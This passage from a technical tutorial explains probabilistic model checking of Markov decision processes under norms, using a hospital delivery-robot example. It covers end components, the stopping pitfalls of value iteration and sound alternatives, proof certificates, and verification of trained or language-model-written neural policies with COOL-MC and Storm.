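Both algorithms look for one policy that works. Checking every policy requires changing one condition in the backward search, so that a state is added only if *each* of its actions has a possible next state in the set. For the robot, r and l are still added, but s is not, because "wait" leads only to s. The states left out, s and b, are those from which some policy never reaches the goal.

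We can find the states from which every policy reaches the goal with probability 1 by starting with the set {r, l, g} from this search and repeatedly deleting any state with an action that might lead outside the set. This leaves only g. The table compares the four checks and gives the names of the corresponding PRISM routines, where E means that a policy exists and A means all policies.

| States from which ... | Robot | Robot with the repaired corridor | Routine |
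|---|---|---|---|
| every policy arrives with probability 0 (dead ends) | b | b | Prob0A |
| some policy arrives with probability 0 | s, b | s, b | Prob0E |
| some policy arrives with probability 1 | g | s, l, g | Prob1E |
| every policy arrives with probability 1 | g | g | Prob1A |

For a fixed policy, whose induced Markov chain has no open choices, "some" and "every" give the same result.

### Adding a prohibition

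To include a prohibition, the program deletes what is forbidden and searches again. If the prohibition is absolute, the program first deletes the forbidden states and then every action that might lead to them. If this leaves a state with no actions, the program deletes that state too, along with every action that might lead to it, and repeats this until there is nothing more to delete.

N1 removes the ward r and with it the action "short". The backward search on the rest still finds l and s, so the robot can reach g lawfully, though not with certainty, because the corridor may lead to b. If N2 also applies, l and "long" are removed too, and the only action left in s is "wait". The search now finds only g, so s is a dead end and the robot can't meet any required probability of reaching g above zero. The norms are the cause, since s was not a dead end before the deletions, but finding which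 norms are responsible takes further searches with some of them left out.

A bound on the joined formula, such as P≥0.85 [¬r U g], requires deleting less than an absolute ban does. Suppose a loose door in the corridor occasionally lets the robot roll into the ward. An absolute ban then forbids "go" in l, which leaves l with no actions, so "long" is removed too and s becomes a dead end. Under the joined formula, a run through the loose door counts as a failure, but the other runs through the corridor still count as successes. The program therefore keeps the actions and only makes r a final state, so that no path continues from the ward to the goal. The backward search then finds s.

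If a norm needs memory, the program deletes the product states whose status is "violated". For N3, it deletes (g, violated) and then the action "go" in (r, owing), because that action might lead to (g, violated). The robot can still enter the ward, but it has to report before it leaves.

### End components

The robot can still obey both norms, N1 and N2, by waiting at s forever. This is an example of staying in an end component. An end component consists of a set of states and at least one action for each of them. These actions must never lead out of the set, and they must allow the agent to get from any state in the set to any other. A single state is enough if one of its actions leads back to it, as *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) states in its definition.

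So s with "wait" is an end component, as are g and b, each with "stay". The states s and l with "long" and "go" do not form one, because "go" can also take the robot to g or b, even if it first goes back and forth between s and l for a while.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) states that, under any policy, a run eventually enters a maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) and stays there for ever with probability 1. The robot therefore eventually delivers, breaks down or waits for ever. An agent that complies for ever without reaching the goal must end up in an end component that contains no goal state. Listing these components shows a designer where an agent could stall.

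The standard algorithm for finding maximal end components splits the graph into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states that can all reach one another. It then deletes every action that might leave its component, and repeats both steps until no such action remains. On the robot without norms, the first split puts s and l together and leaves r, g and b on their own. The algorithm deletes "short", because it leads to r, and "go" in both r and l. State l can then no longer reach s, so the second split separates them and the algorithm deletes "long" as well. The maximal end components are s with "wait", g with "stay" and b with "stay".

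*INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) saves time by deleting some actions before the split is complete. Its algorithm picks a state and collects every state reachable from it. An action that might lead from outside this collection into it can't belong to any end component, because there is no way back. If the algorithm picks r, it collects r, g and b, and can immediately delete "short" and the "go" in l. On 368 benchmark problems, with a limit of 240 seconds each, it solved 19 more than the closest earlier algorithm. On the 149 that both solved, it was 3.81 times as fast on average. The theoretical bound did not improve, but in practice the earlier algorithm had already beaten algorithms with better bounds.

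End components also extend the backward search to norms over infinite runs, such as a duty to keep returning to the charger. Kasenberg and Scheutz call an end component of the product accepting if, for at least one pair of the Rabin automaton, it contains a state that the run must visit infinitely often and none that it may visit only finitely often. Once inside, an agent that chooses only among the component's actions, giving each positive probability, visits all its states infinitely often with probability 1 and so satisfies the norm. The search can therefore treat the states of accepting end components as goal states. In numerical methods, however, end components can prevent upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal from converging to the true value, and Brázdil and colleagues identify them as the only cause of this failure.

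### The actions that keep the goal open

The result of the backward search also gives, for each state, the actions after which lawful arrival remains possible. These are the actions with at least one possible next state in the final set. In the product for N3 they are:

| Product state | Actions that keep lawful arrival possible |
|---|---|
| (s, clear) | short, long, wait |
| (l, clear) | go |
| (r, owing) | report |
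| (r, clear) | report, go |

A stricter rule would allow only actions that can't lead to a dead end. This is too strict for the original robot, because "go" is the only action in l and may lead to b. The rule makes sense with the repaired corridor, where it allows "go" in l. If the robot also has to stay certain of arriving, the rule allows "long" and "wait" in s but not "short".

The lists contain "wait" because a robot that waits once can still leave at the next step. But an agent that always picks a listed action could wait forever and never arrive. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a similar list, of the actions that preserve the best chance of keeping the norms, and require the agent to give every listed action a nonzero probability. Under N1, a robot that tosses a coin between "long" and "wait" eventually leaves s with probability 1 and arrives with probability 0.875, the same as if it always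 chose "long". Another option is to record the round in which the search found each state, and allow only actions that may lead to a state found earlier than the current one. This keeps "long" and removes "wait", because the search finds l before s.

### How much pruning dead ends saves

In probabilistic planning, a state is often a combination of many facts, and the graph may be too large to build. Planners then have to recognise dead ends as they come across them. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) does this by assuming that the agent can choose the outcome of each action. If the agent can't reach the goal even then, the state is a dead end. Where the agent has a limited budget, such as money or fuel, the paper also discards a state if a lower bound on the remaining cost exceeds the budget left.

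The experiments covered 925 tasks whose graphs have no cycles, and planners had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. Value iteration, which computes the probability of reaching the goal from every state, solved 546 tasks without pruning and 658 with the best pruning method. For a search that visits only promising states, the number rose from 581 to 718. The benefit of pruning varied widely between kinds of task. In a transport problem with limited fuel, pruning cut the average number of states visited by value iteration from about 2.8 million to 6,900, and the average time from 15.6 seconds to 0.4. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the number of solved tasks rose only from 57 to 63 out of 90.

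Value iteration solved only 533 tasks when it used a method that recognises every dead end, fewer than with no pruning, because the preparation often took too much time or memory. A few good rules for recognising dead ends may be enough. The program by Kolobov and colleagues learns short combinations of facts that prove a state to be a dead end, and in competition problems with millions of dead ends, a dozen or two of these combinations typically covered them. These rules never discard a state from which the goal is reachable, and some planners used them to solve problems they could not solve before.

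### Between possible and certain

The robot's best probability of arriving under N1 is 0.875, but a graph check can establish only that it lies strictly between 0 and 1, not whether it is above or below 0.9. The result would be the same if "go" in the corridor succeeded once in a hundred attempts. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore don't affect the check, as long as the list of possible transitions is right. But even a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent breakdown rules out certainty, so a machine that can break down this way will seldom pass the check for probability 1.

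The graph checks are still worth running before a numerical computation. Forejt and colleagues note that numerical algorithms often need the states with probability 0 as input, and that also fixing the states with probability 1 can reduce rounding errors and save time. Under N1, the checks fix g at 1 and b at 0, leaving only s and l to compute.

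## Computing the probability of reaching the goal without a violation

To compute the values that the graph checks leave open, let V(x) be the highest probability of compliant reachability that any policy attains from state x. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

- V(x) = 0 if x is forbidden or a dead end.
- V(x) = 1 if x is a goal state and not forbidden.
- V(x) = maxₐ Σ_y P(x, a, y) · V(y) in every other state.

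The sum is the probability-weighted average value of the next states, and taking the maximum selects the action with the highest average. If checking a norm requires memory of earlier steps, x is a state of the product MDP.

For the robot under N1, V(g) = 1 and V(r) = V(b) = 0, which leaves two equations:

V(l) = 0.7 + 0.2 · V(s)

V(s) = max(0, V(l), V(s))

The three entries in the maximum belong to "short", "long" and "wait". If the robot takes the long way, V(s) equals V(l), and both equal the solution of V = 0.7 + 0.2V, which is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. This is 0.075 less than the 0.95 the robot can achieve without the norm, and it meets the requirement of 0.85 but not the one of 0.9.

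Because of the entry for "wait", the two equations have more than one solution. V(s) = 1 and V(l) = 0.9 also solve them, since 0.7 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.9 and the maximum of 0, 0.9 and 1 is 1. This solution gives waiting in s a value of 1, although a robot that waits forever never makes the delivery. The true values are always the smallest solution, as Hartmanns and Kaminski explain in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019). The "wait" entry can also lead to a bad policy, even when the values are correct. At the true values, "long" and "wait" both attain the maximum in s, so a program that picks any maximising action might choose to wait forever.

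### Value iteration

A model with a million states has up to a million such equations, and the maximum prevents a program from solving them like ordinary linear equations. The most common method is value iteration, which starts with a guess and improves it round by round. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) note that most programs in tool competitions rely on variants of it. The basic version is short:

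```
V := 1 in the goal states, 0 in all other states
repeat
    for every state x that is not a goal, forbidden or a dead end
        new(x) := the highest average of V that an action in x gives
    change := the largest difference between new and V
    V := new
until change < tolerance
return V
```

After k rounds, V(x) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from x within k steps without a violation. For the robot in s, this probability is 0.7 after two rounds, 0.84 after four and 0.868 after six, corresponding to one, two and three attempts at the corridor. The difference from 0.875 shrinks to a fifth of its previous size every two rounds but never becomes zero.

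Many implementations overwrite each value as soon as they compute the new one. If the program updates l before s, the robot's value reaches 0.868 after three rounds instead of six. The order in which states are updated therefore affects the speed. Storm and mcsta, the model checker in the Modest toolset, work backwards from the states farthest from the start. When Hartmanns and colleagues shuffled the states, value iteration took two to eight times as long.

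The computed values approach the true probability from below. Once the robot's value reaches 0.868, the requirement of 0.85 is settled, because the true probability can't be lower than 0.868. The requirement of 0.9 is harder to settle, because the values stay below 0.9 in every round computed, but that alone doesn't rule out a higher value in a later round.

### Why small changes do not mean a small error

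The algorithm above stops when the values barely change. Suppose an agent is in a state where it stays put with probability 0.9999 and moves to the goal or to a failure state with probability 0.00005 each. It leaves eventually, and both exits are equally likely, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.5. But the first round of value iteration raises the value from 0 to only 0.00005. If the tolerance is 0.0001, the program stops there and returns 0.00005.

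Many programs divide the change by the new value before comparing it with the tolerance. This helps here, but with the same tolerance the program would still stop after about 6,900 rounds with a value of about 0.25, half the true probability. Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that the tolerance generally has no formal relation to the error of the result.

The rule has caused the standard tools to return inaccurate probabilities. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP in which the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both programs returned 0.7248. With a tolerance a hundred times smaller, the result was 0.7497, but the output did not show how far off either number was.

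Stopping value iteration early can also leave the agent with the wrong policy. Hartmanns and colleagues built a model with two chains of states, one leading to the goal and the other to failure. Each step moves the agent forward with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends it back to the start. The agent can also jump, which takes it to the goal or to failure with equal probability. The best policy keeps stepping nearly everywhere and succeeds with probability 2/3. But value iteration carries the benefit of stepping back through the chain only one state per round, and until then jumping looks better. For chains of length 20, plain value iteration in Storm and mcsta returned 0.5.

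In a compliance check, an error matters most when the true value is near the required one. If a designer checks the robot with a tolerance of 0.05, the computation stops after the fifth round, because the only change is in l, from 0.84 to 0.868. The value in s is still 0.84, so the designer would wrongly conclude that no policy meets the requirement of 0.85.

That mistake is at least cautious. When the requirement limits the probability of a violation, however, an underestimate can let a noncompliant policy pass. If the failure state in the first example is forbidden, the agent enters it with probability 0.5, but the program returns 0.00005. The policy would then pass a check that allows one violation in a thousand runs, even though it breaks the norm in half of them.

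Value iteration is guaranteed to be accurate after a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the model. Brázdil and colleagues consider this bound far too pessimistic to use as a stopping rule for most models.

### Interval iteration

A better stopping rule also needs an upper bound. Haddad and Monmege (2014) proposed running value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. The run from above starts with 1 in every state whose probability is unknown. The true value always lies between the two runs' values, so the program can stop when they are close enough and return the midpoint. Brázdil and colleagues report that they arrived at the same rule independently in an earlier version of their work.

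For the robot under N1, the two runs give these values in s:

| Rounds | Lower value | Upper value without "wait" | Upper value with "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.868 | 0.876 | 1 |

If we remove "wait", four rounds are enough to prove that no policy meets the requirement of 0.9, and six are enough to prove that some policy meets 0.85. If "wait" stays in the model, the upper value of s remains at 1. Waiting leads from s back to s, so its average is the current upper value of s, and the maximum over the actions can't fall below that. The upper run therefore converges to the false solution V(s) = 1 and V(l) = 0.9.

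To fix this, the program collapses each end component, a set of states in which the agent can stay forever, into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. In s, this removes "wait". If the robot could also shuttle between s and a lobby, the two would become one state with the actions that lead out of the pair. Collapsing doesn't lower the best probability of reaching the goal, since an agent that stays in such a set forever never gets there.

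To find the *lowest* probability over all policies, the program can skip collapsing and only has to fix the probability at 0 for every state from which some policy never reaches the goal. A graph check finds these states.

Baier and colleagues (2017) extended interval iteration to expected totals, such as the time or energy that a delivery takes. Unlike a probability, which is at most 1, a total has no upper bound known in advance, so they derive one from the graph by bounding the average number of times the agent visits each state.

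The guarantee can require many rounds of computation. For the agent that stays put with probability 0.9999, the two runs need about 85,000 rounds before the midpoint is certain to be within 0.0001 of the true probability. On the small MDP for which PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, Quatmann and Katoen measured roughly 300,000 rounds with interval iteration in both programs. Some requirements also stay undecided. If the hospital asked for a probability of exactly 0.875, the lower value would always be slightly too low and the upper value slightly too high.

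### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen compute both bounds from a different pair of numbers. For a fixed policy, let Aₖ(x) be the probability of reaching the goal from x within k steps without a violation, and Bₖ(x) the probability that after k steps the agent has reached neither the goal nor a state from which the probability of doing so without a violation is 0. The true probability is Aₖ(x) plus the probability that the agent has reached neither within k steps but later reaches the goal without a violation.

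Let m be the highest true probability among the open states. The open runs contribute at most Bₖ(x) · m. For the state with probability m, this gives m ≤ Aₖ + Bₖ · m, so m ≤ Aₖ / (1 − Bₖ). This state is unknown, so the program uses the largest such ratio over all open states as its upper bound on m. Similarly, the smallest ratio is a lower bound on the lowest true probability among the open states. Both bounds require Bₖ to be less than 1 for every open state.

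In the example with the slow exit, A₁ is 0.00005 and B₁ is 0.9999, so the only ratio is 0.00005 / 0.0001 = 0.5, and the upper and lower bounds agree after one round. For the robot under "long", the program needs two rounds because the robot is certain to be in the corridor one step after s, so B₁(s) is 1. After two steps, A₂ is 0.7 and B₂ is 0.2 in both s and l, and the ratio is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

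Most models have open states with different ratios, so the bounds converge more gradually. Quatmann and Katoen extend the method to MDPs, where the best action may change from round to round, and report an average speed-up of about 20%. As with interval iteration, the program must first collapse the end components.

### Optimistic value iteration

Plain value iteration usually gets close to the true value even though it can't prove it. Hartmanns and Kaminski use this in three steps:

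1. Run plain value iteration until the values barely change.
2. Add a small amount to each value to get a candidate upper bound.
3. Apply further rounds to the candidate. If no value rises, the candidate is a true upper bound. If the values all rise, or if the lower values overtake the candidate, reject it and return to step 1 with a smaller tolerance.

The test in the third step works because the true values are the smallest solution of the Bellman equation. If a round raises none of the current values, each must be at least as large as the corresponding true value.

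After six rounds, the robot's lower value is 0.868 in both s and l. Adding 0.01 gives a candidate upper bound of 0.878. The next round lowers the value of l to 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.878 = 0.8756 and leaves s at 0.878. Since neither value rises, the true value is at most 0.878. Adding only 0.005 gives a candidate of 0.873. The next round raises the value of l to 0.8746, and the value of s rises one round later, so the program rejects this candidate.

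The first candidate passes even if "wait" is still in the model, since waiting keeps s at 0.878. Hartmanns and Kaminski therefore present their method's ability to work without collapsing end components as an advantage. But in later measurements by Hartmanns and colleagues, optimistic value iteration finished on several models with large end components only after the program had collapsed them.

### Methods that compute the exact value

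Linear programming avoids rounds altogether. It finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under a list of linear inequalities. For the highest probability of reaching the goal, each state gets a variable and each action an inequality, which requires the state's value to be at least the average that the action gives. For the robot under N1, the program is:

- minimise V(s) + V(l)
- subject to V(l) ≥ 0.7 + 0.2 · V(s), V(s) ≥ V(l), V(s) ≥ V(s) and both values between 0 and 1

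The first two inequalities together require V(s) ≥ 0.7 + 0.2 · V(s), so V(s) is at least 0.875, and minimising V(s) gives 0.875. The inequality for "wait", V(s) ≥ V(s), is always true, so it doesn't affect the result. Linear programming is also the only method that Hartmanns and colleagues know to run in polynomial time. Value iteration and policy iteration take exponential time in the worst case.

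Policy iteration improves a policy instead of a list of values. It starts with any policy, computes the values of its induced Markov chain by solving linear equations, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats this until no switch improves the policy. If the robot starts with "wait", the values are V(s) = 0 and V(l) = 0.7. The action "long" would give 0.7 in s, so the method switches to it. Under "long", both values are 0.875, and neither "wait" nor "short" gives more, so the method stops. It always ends because there are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies and each switch improves the current one. It must not switch between equally good actions, or it might return to "wait".

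A third exact method, rational search, starts from the result of value iteration and looks for a nearby fraction that solves the equation. The robot's value after eight rounds is 0.8736, so the search might try 7/8 and confirm that 0.7 + 0.2 · 7/8 equals 7/8. The program must again collapse the end components first, because otherwise a false solution would pass the same test.

These methods are exact only if the computer works with exact fractions. Most implementations use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and the resulting errors can be large. On the model with the two chains, every floating-point linear-programming solver returned wrong results once the chains reached a certain length, between 19 and 35 depending on the solver. Stricter settings only increased the length at which the solvers failed.

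Policy iteration has a similar weakness. Hartmanns and colleagues prove it with a small model in which the initial policy succeeds with probability 0.1 and the best one with probability 0.5. Tiny errors in evaluating each policy, all within the evaluation program's stated precision, can hide the advantage of the better action and make policy iteration stop at the initial policy.

### How the methods compare in practice

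Hartmanns and colleagues compared the methods on 80 problems, 35 about probabilities and 45 about expected totals. They gave each run 15 minutes and counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than a thousandth of the true value. The table lists their results for Storm.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
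| Optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming, floating-point (Gurobi) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Policy iteration, exact | 27 | 0 | 53 |
| Rational search, exact | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Linear programming, exact (SoPlex) | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Plain value iteration was the fastest method, but it got 5 of the 80 problems wrong. The two sound methods solved more problems and made no errors. Neither was consistently faster, and on many problems the choice between Storm and mcsta mattered as much as the choice of method. Linear programming did poorly despite its better theoretical bound.

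Preparation greatly improves the exact methods. Exact policy iteration solved up to 50 problems instead of 27 when the program split the model into parts and solved them one after another. Starting policy iteration from a policy that value iteration found helped further.

In mcsta, the supposedly sound methods also produced wrong results, with 2 from optimistic value iteration, 12 from interval iteration and 13 from sound value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that this is at least partly due to bugs in the code that collapses end components, which a proof of the method's soundness doesn't rule out.

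The ranking also depends on the models. A separate set of 200 problems came from software that monitors a running system and estimates its risk. Their models contain many transitions back to the start. Policy iteration and linear programming clearly beat the methods based on value iteration on these problems, and plain value iteration was often wrong. The same difficulty arises when an agent may have to start over many times, like a robot with a corridor that is nearly always blocked.

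Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that no method is best for everything, but that optimistic value iteration is a sensible default. For compliance checks, that default seems right as long as the required probability lies clearly outside the computed interval. If it lies inside, the designer can compute a narrower interval or use exact arithmetic. Only exact arithmetic can settle a requirement like 0.875 for the robot.

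PRISM and Storm use some variant of value iteration by default, according to Brázdil and colleagues (2024). This variant may not be sound. Both programs can run interval iteration, and Storm can also compute with exact fractions, so it is safer to choose the method explicitly when a result is close to the limit.

### Certificates

Even with a sound method, the designer must trust a large program to carry it out correctly. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways a model checker can go wrong: programming errors, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in other software that it calls. The paper proposes that the model checker produce a certificate along with its result. A certificate is a short proof that a much simpler program can check.

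A certificate for an upper bound is a list of values that a round of value iteration doesn't raise. Optimistic value iteration uses the same kind of test. The values 0.88 for s and l, 1 for g, and 0 for r and b prove that the robot can't meet the requirement of 0.9 under N1. The checker computes 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.88 = 0.876 for l, which is below 0.88, and max(0, 0.88, 0.88) = 0.88 for s. No value rises, so no policy delivers lawfully with a probability above 0.88. A hospital manager could verify this with a calculator, without knowing how the model checker found the values.

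Lower bounds are harder to certify, because a list of values that a round doesn't *lower* can still be wrong. The false solution V(s) = 1 and V(l) = 0.9 is one such list. The certificate therefore also gives each state a rank, a whole number or infinity, to show that the agent makes progress. Outside the goal, each state with a finite rank must have an action whose average is at least the state's stated value and that can lead to a state of lower rank. Every state with a positive value needs a finite rank.

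For the robot, we can certify a lower bound of 0.86 by assigning this value to s and l, and ranks 0, 1 and 2 to g, l and s. In l, the average of "go" is 0.872, which is at least 0.86, and "go" may lead to g, which has a lower rank. In s, the average of "long" is 0.86, and "long" leads to l, which also has a lower rank. All conditions hold, so some policy meets the requirement of 0.85.

The false solution fails because "long" gives only 0.9 in s, less than the stated value of 1. The only action left is "wait", which leads back to s, so a finite rank for s would have to be lower than itself. The rank must therefore be infinite, and the checker rejects the certificate.

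Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that no valid certificate supports a false bound. They also generated a formally verified certificate checker from this work. The model checker can remain unverified because the certificate checker rejects any certificate that doesn't prove the stated bounds. These rejections helped them find and fix programming errors while they were adding certificates to Storm.

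The checker computes with exact fractions, but Storm usually finds the values with floating-point numbers, and a rounding error in the last digit can invalidate a certificate. One solution is to round every lower value down and every upper value up. This keeps the bounds correct but can slow the computation or stop it from converging. Another is to move each value only part of the way towards its new value in each iteration, so that it keeps changing in the same direction by more than the rounding error. This also takes more iterations. In the experiments, interval iteration found significantly more valid certificates with careful rounding than without it. Chatterjee and colleagues used their certificates to formally certify, for the first time, the reference results in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection of test problems for probabilistic model checkers.

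## Verifying a trained policy

The computations so far search for the best policy, but a hospital that buys a delivery robot gets one particular policy, which is often a neural network. The network takes features of the current state, such as position and battery level, and uses layers of numerical weights to compute a score for each action. The robot then takes the action with the highest score. Training sets the weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the robot will stay out of the ward.

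A checker needs only the action that the network selects in each state the robot can reach. It can get these actions by running the network, without reading the weights.

### Building the Markov chain state by state

The program starts in the initial state and follows only the actions that the policy selects:

```
queue := the initial state
while the queue is not empty
    take a state x from the queue
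    a := the action that the policy selects in x
    for every state y with P(x, a, y) > 0
        add the transition from x to y to the chain
        if y is new, put it in the queue
compute the property on the chain
```

Suppose the delivery robot's network selects "long" in s. The program adds the transition to l and queries the network there, where the only available action leads to g, s or b. The program never reaches r, so the finished chain has four states, and the probability of reaching g is 0.875. If the network selects "wait" in s instead, the chain contains only s.

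The chain has no actions left to choose, so the program only has to run one backward search for the states with probability 0 and then solve a system of linear equations.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) made this method available for neural networks through a tool built on top of Storm. As Storm builds the model, it calls the network to get each action. The size and architecture of the network therefore don't matter, whereas methods that translate the network into constraints work only for some architectures. Two 2026 papers, also with the short title *COOL-MC*, apply the tool to practical problems, one to a stock of blood platelets and the other to the maintenance of several bridges.

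The network's input may differ from the state in the model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a policy that chooses drug doses for patients with sepsis. Each state in the model is identified by a number, but the network takes 47 clinical measurements as input. The program therefore looks up a state's measurements before it queries the network.

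To check a norm that depends on past events, such as the duty to report before arriving (N3), the program runs the norm automaton alongside the model. The queue then holds pairs of a position and an automaton state, such as (r, owing), and the program passes only the position to a network trained on positions. If this network selects "go" in r, the chain moves from (r, owing) to (g, violated) with probability 0.95, and the check finds the violation.

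### How much smaller the chain is

Gross and colleagues compared the full MDPs of several environments with the chains of trained policies:

| Environment | States, MDP | States, chain | Transitions, MDP | Transitions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 152 | 34 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Stock Market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

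The taxi's state combines its position, its fuel and the passenger's location and destination. A taxi that drives sensibly never reaches most of these combinations, so the chain contains only 3% of the states. In the collision task, the agent has to avoid two obstacles that move independently of the policy, and the chain contains all one million ways to place the agent and the obstacles on 100 squares.

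Even there, the chain has only a quarter of the MDP's transitions, because one action per state remains. Storm couldn't hold the full collision MDP on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, but it built the chain in 3,106 seconds and checked it in 226. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had nearly three million states, and the check failed.

A policy's result is easier to judge when compared with the best possible value. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, and under the trained policy it fell into the water with probability 0.18. A later study found that the best possible probability of reaching the goal on this grid was 0.822, so more training could hardly have helped.

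The chain also helps show what a policy relies on. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) took a taxi policy that completes two jobs with probability 1 and cut the network's connections from the inputs for the passenger's destination and the number of finished jobs. The probability fell to 0.25, which suggests that the policy was in effect choosing among four destinations at random.

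If a robot will have coarser sensors than the network had in training, checking a single action per state is not enough. For a taxi that can't distinguish 8, 9 and 10 units of fuel, COOL-MC includes every action that the network would select at any of these levels. The result is an MDP smaller than the original, and the lowest and highest probabilities of an outcome in it bound the probability of that outcome for the taxi.

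### Randomised policies

Many training methods produce policies that draw their actions at random. The chain then has to include every action with positive probability, and its transitions are weighted averages:

P^π(x, y) = Σₐ π(a | x) · P(x, a, y)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy selects action a in state x. For the robot that tosses a coin in state s, the chain contains all five states of the MDP.

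COOL-MC at first checked only the most likely action in each state. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) compared this approach with checking the full randomised policy and with checking the whole MDP, using networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their test environments included Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road; Crazy Climber, where a climber avoids falling objects; and Avoidance, where an agent has to keep clear of two moving obstacles for 100 steps.

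| Property | | Most likely action only | Randomised policy | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | Probability | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| | States | 123 | 496 | 496 |
| Crazy Climber: collide | Probability | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | States | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 |
| Avoidance: collide | Probability | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| | States | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 |

The randomised policy's chain had as many states as the MDP in every case. PPO networks normally give every action a nonzero probability, so the randomised policy can reach every state that any other policy can. Only the number of transitions fell, from 385,024 to 270,336 in Crazy Climber.

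The shortcut was harmless in Freeway and Avoidance, but in Crazy Climber it changed the computed probability of a collision from 1 to 0. The same kind of error can occur with the delivery robot. Suppose its policy selects "wait" in s with probability 0.99 and "short" with probability 0.01. The shortcut keeps only "wait", the most likely action, so under it the robot never enters the ward and never delivers. Under the actual policy, with no deadline, the robot eventually selects "short", so it enters the ward with probability 1 and delivers with probability 0.95.

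One remedy is to install the version that passed the check, in which the robot always takes its most likely action. If the robot must draw its actions at random, the check needs the larger chain, which is slow to build because the program must run the network in every state. For Crazy Climber, building it took 1,313 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the MDP, which needs no network. But the MDP result of 1.0 is only the highest collision probability over all policies.

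### Networks whose weights a language model wrote

A policy network can also be created without training. In work on weight-space programming, Gross had two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the weights of small networks as plain numbers. Gross gave each model the PRISM code of the environment, the required property and a short description. The model then generated a policy and translated it into weights.

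This is possible because such networks can express rules exactly. Each neuron in the hidden layers outputs relu(z) = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If fuel is a whole number, relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4) is 1 when fuel is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. If g₁ and g₂ are two such conditions, relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only when both hold.

The language model can still misjudge the environment or miscalculate, so the procedure has three steps:

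1. **Creation.** The language model writes the weights and lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends for each. A program runs the network on these states and sends any mismatch back for correction.
2. **Dataset repair.** Storm computes the optimal actions on the MDP. The language model sees where its network deviates from them and edits the weights, for up to five rounds.
3. **Model checking.** COOL-MC builds the chain and Storm computes the probability of the property. If it is too low, the language model sees the result and a sample of the network's decisions, and edits the weights again. This step also has at most five rounds.

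The experiments used three environments: Frozen Lake, a stock market in which a trader must grow capital from 5 to 50, and a transporter task in which a taxi with a ten-unit tank must complete two jobs. Each language model had three runs per environment, making 18 runs across all models. A run succeeded if the network came within 0.0001 of the best probability any policy can reach.

| Environment | States in the MDP | Best probability | Optimal actions after creation, DeepSeek | Optimal actions after creation, Kimi | Successful runs |
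|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 0.822 | 100% | 97.9% | 6 of 6 |
| Transporter | 8,560 | 1 | 59.5% | 98.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Stock Market | 14,551 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 6 of 6 |

All 18 runs had succeeded after the first step. The most common mistake was a network with the wrong shape, which occurred in 40 of the 95 answers across all experiments. The cause was nearly always a matrix that had one or two rows more or fewer than the required 32. The program detected these errors before Storm ran.

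Gross then added a norm to the transporter task. The taxi must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until both jobs are done:

P≥1 [¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2]

This is compliant reachability with a required probability of 1. Of the six networks written only for the two jobs, four satisfied the rule with probability 1 and two with probability 0. All six completed both jobs with probability 1, so checking the goal alone could not have distinguished the four that satisfied the rule from the two that didn't.

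When the language models received the rule from the start, all six runs ended with a network that satisfies it. In one run, the newly created network satisfied the rule with probability 1 but chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Dataset repair raised this share to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the rule fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker brought that probability back to 1.

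### Why accuracy is a poor proxy

These results show that the share of states in which a policy chooses an optimal action can overstate or understate how well the policy performs. Two of the transporter networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with probability 1. Their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result, such as those the taxi never enters.

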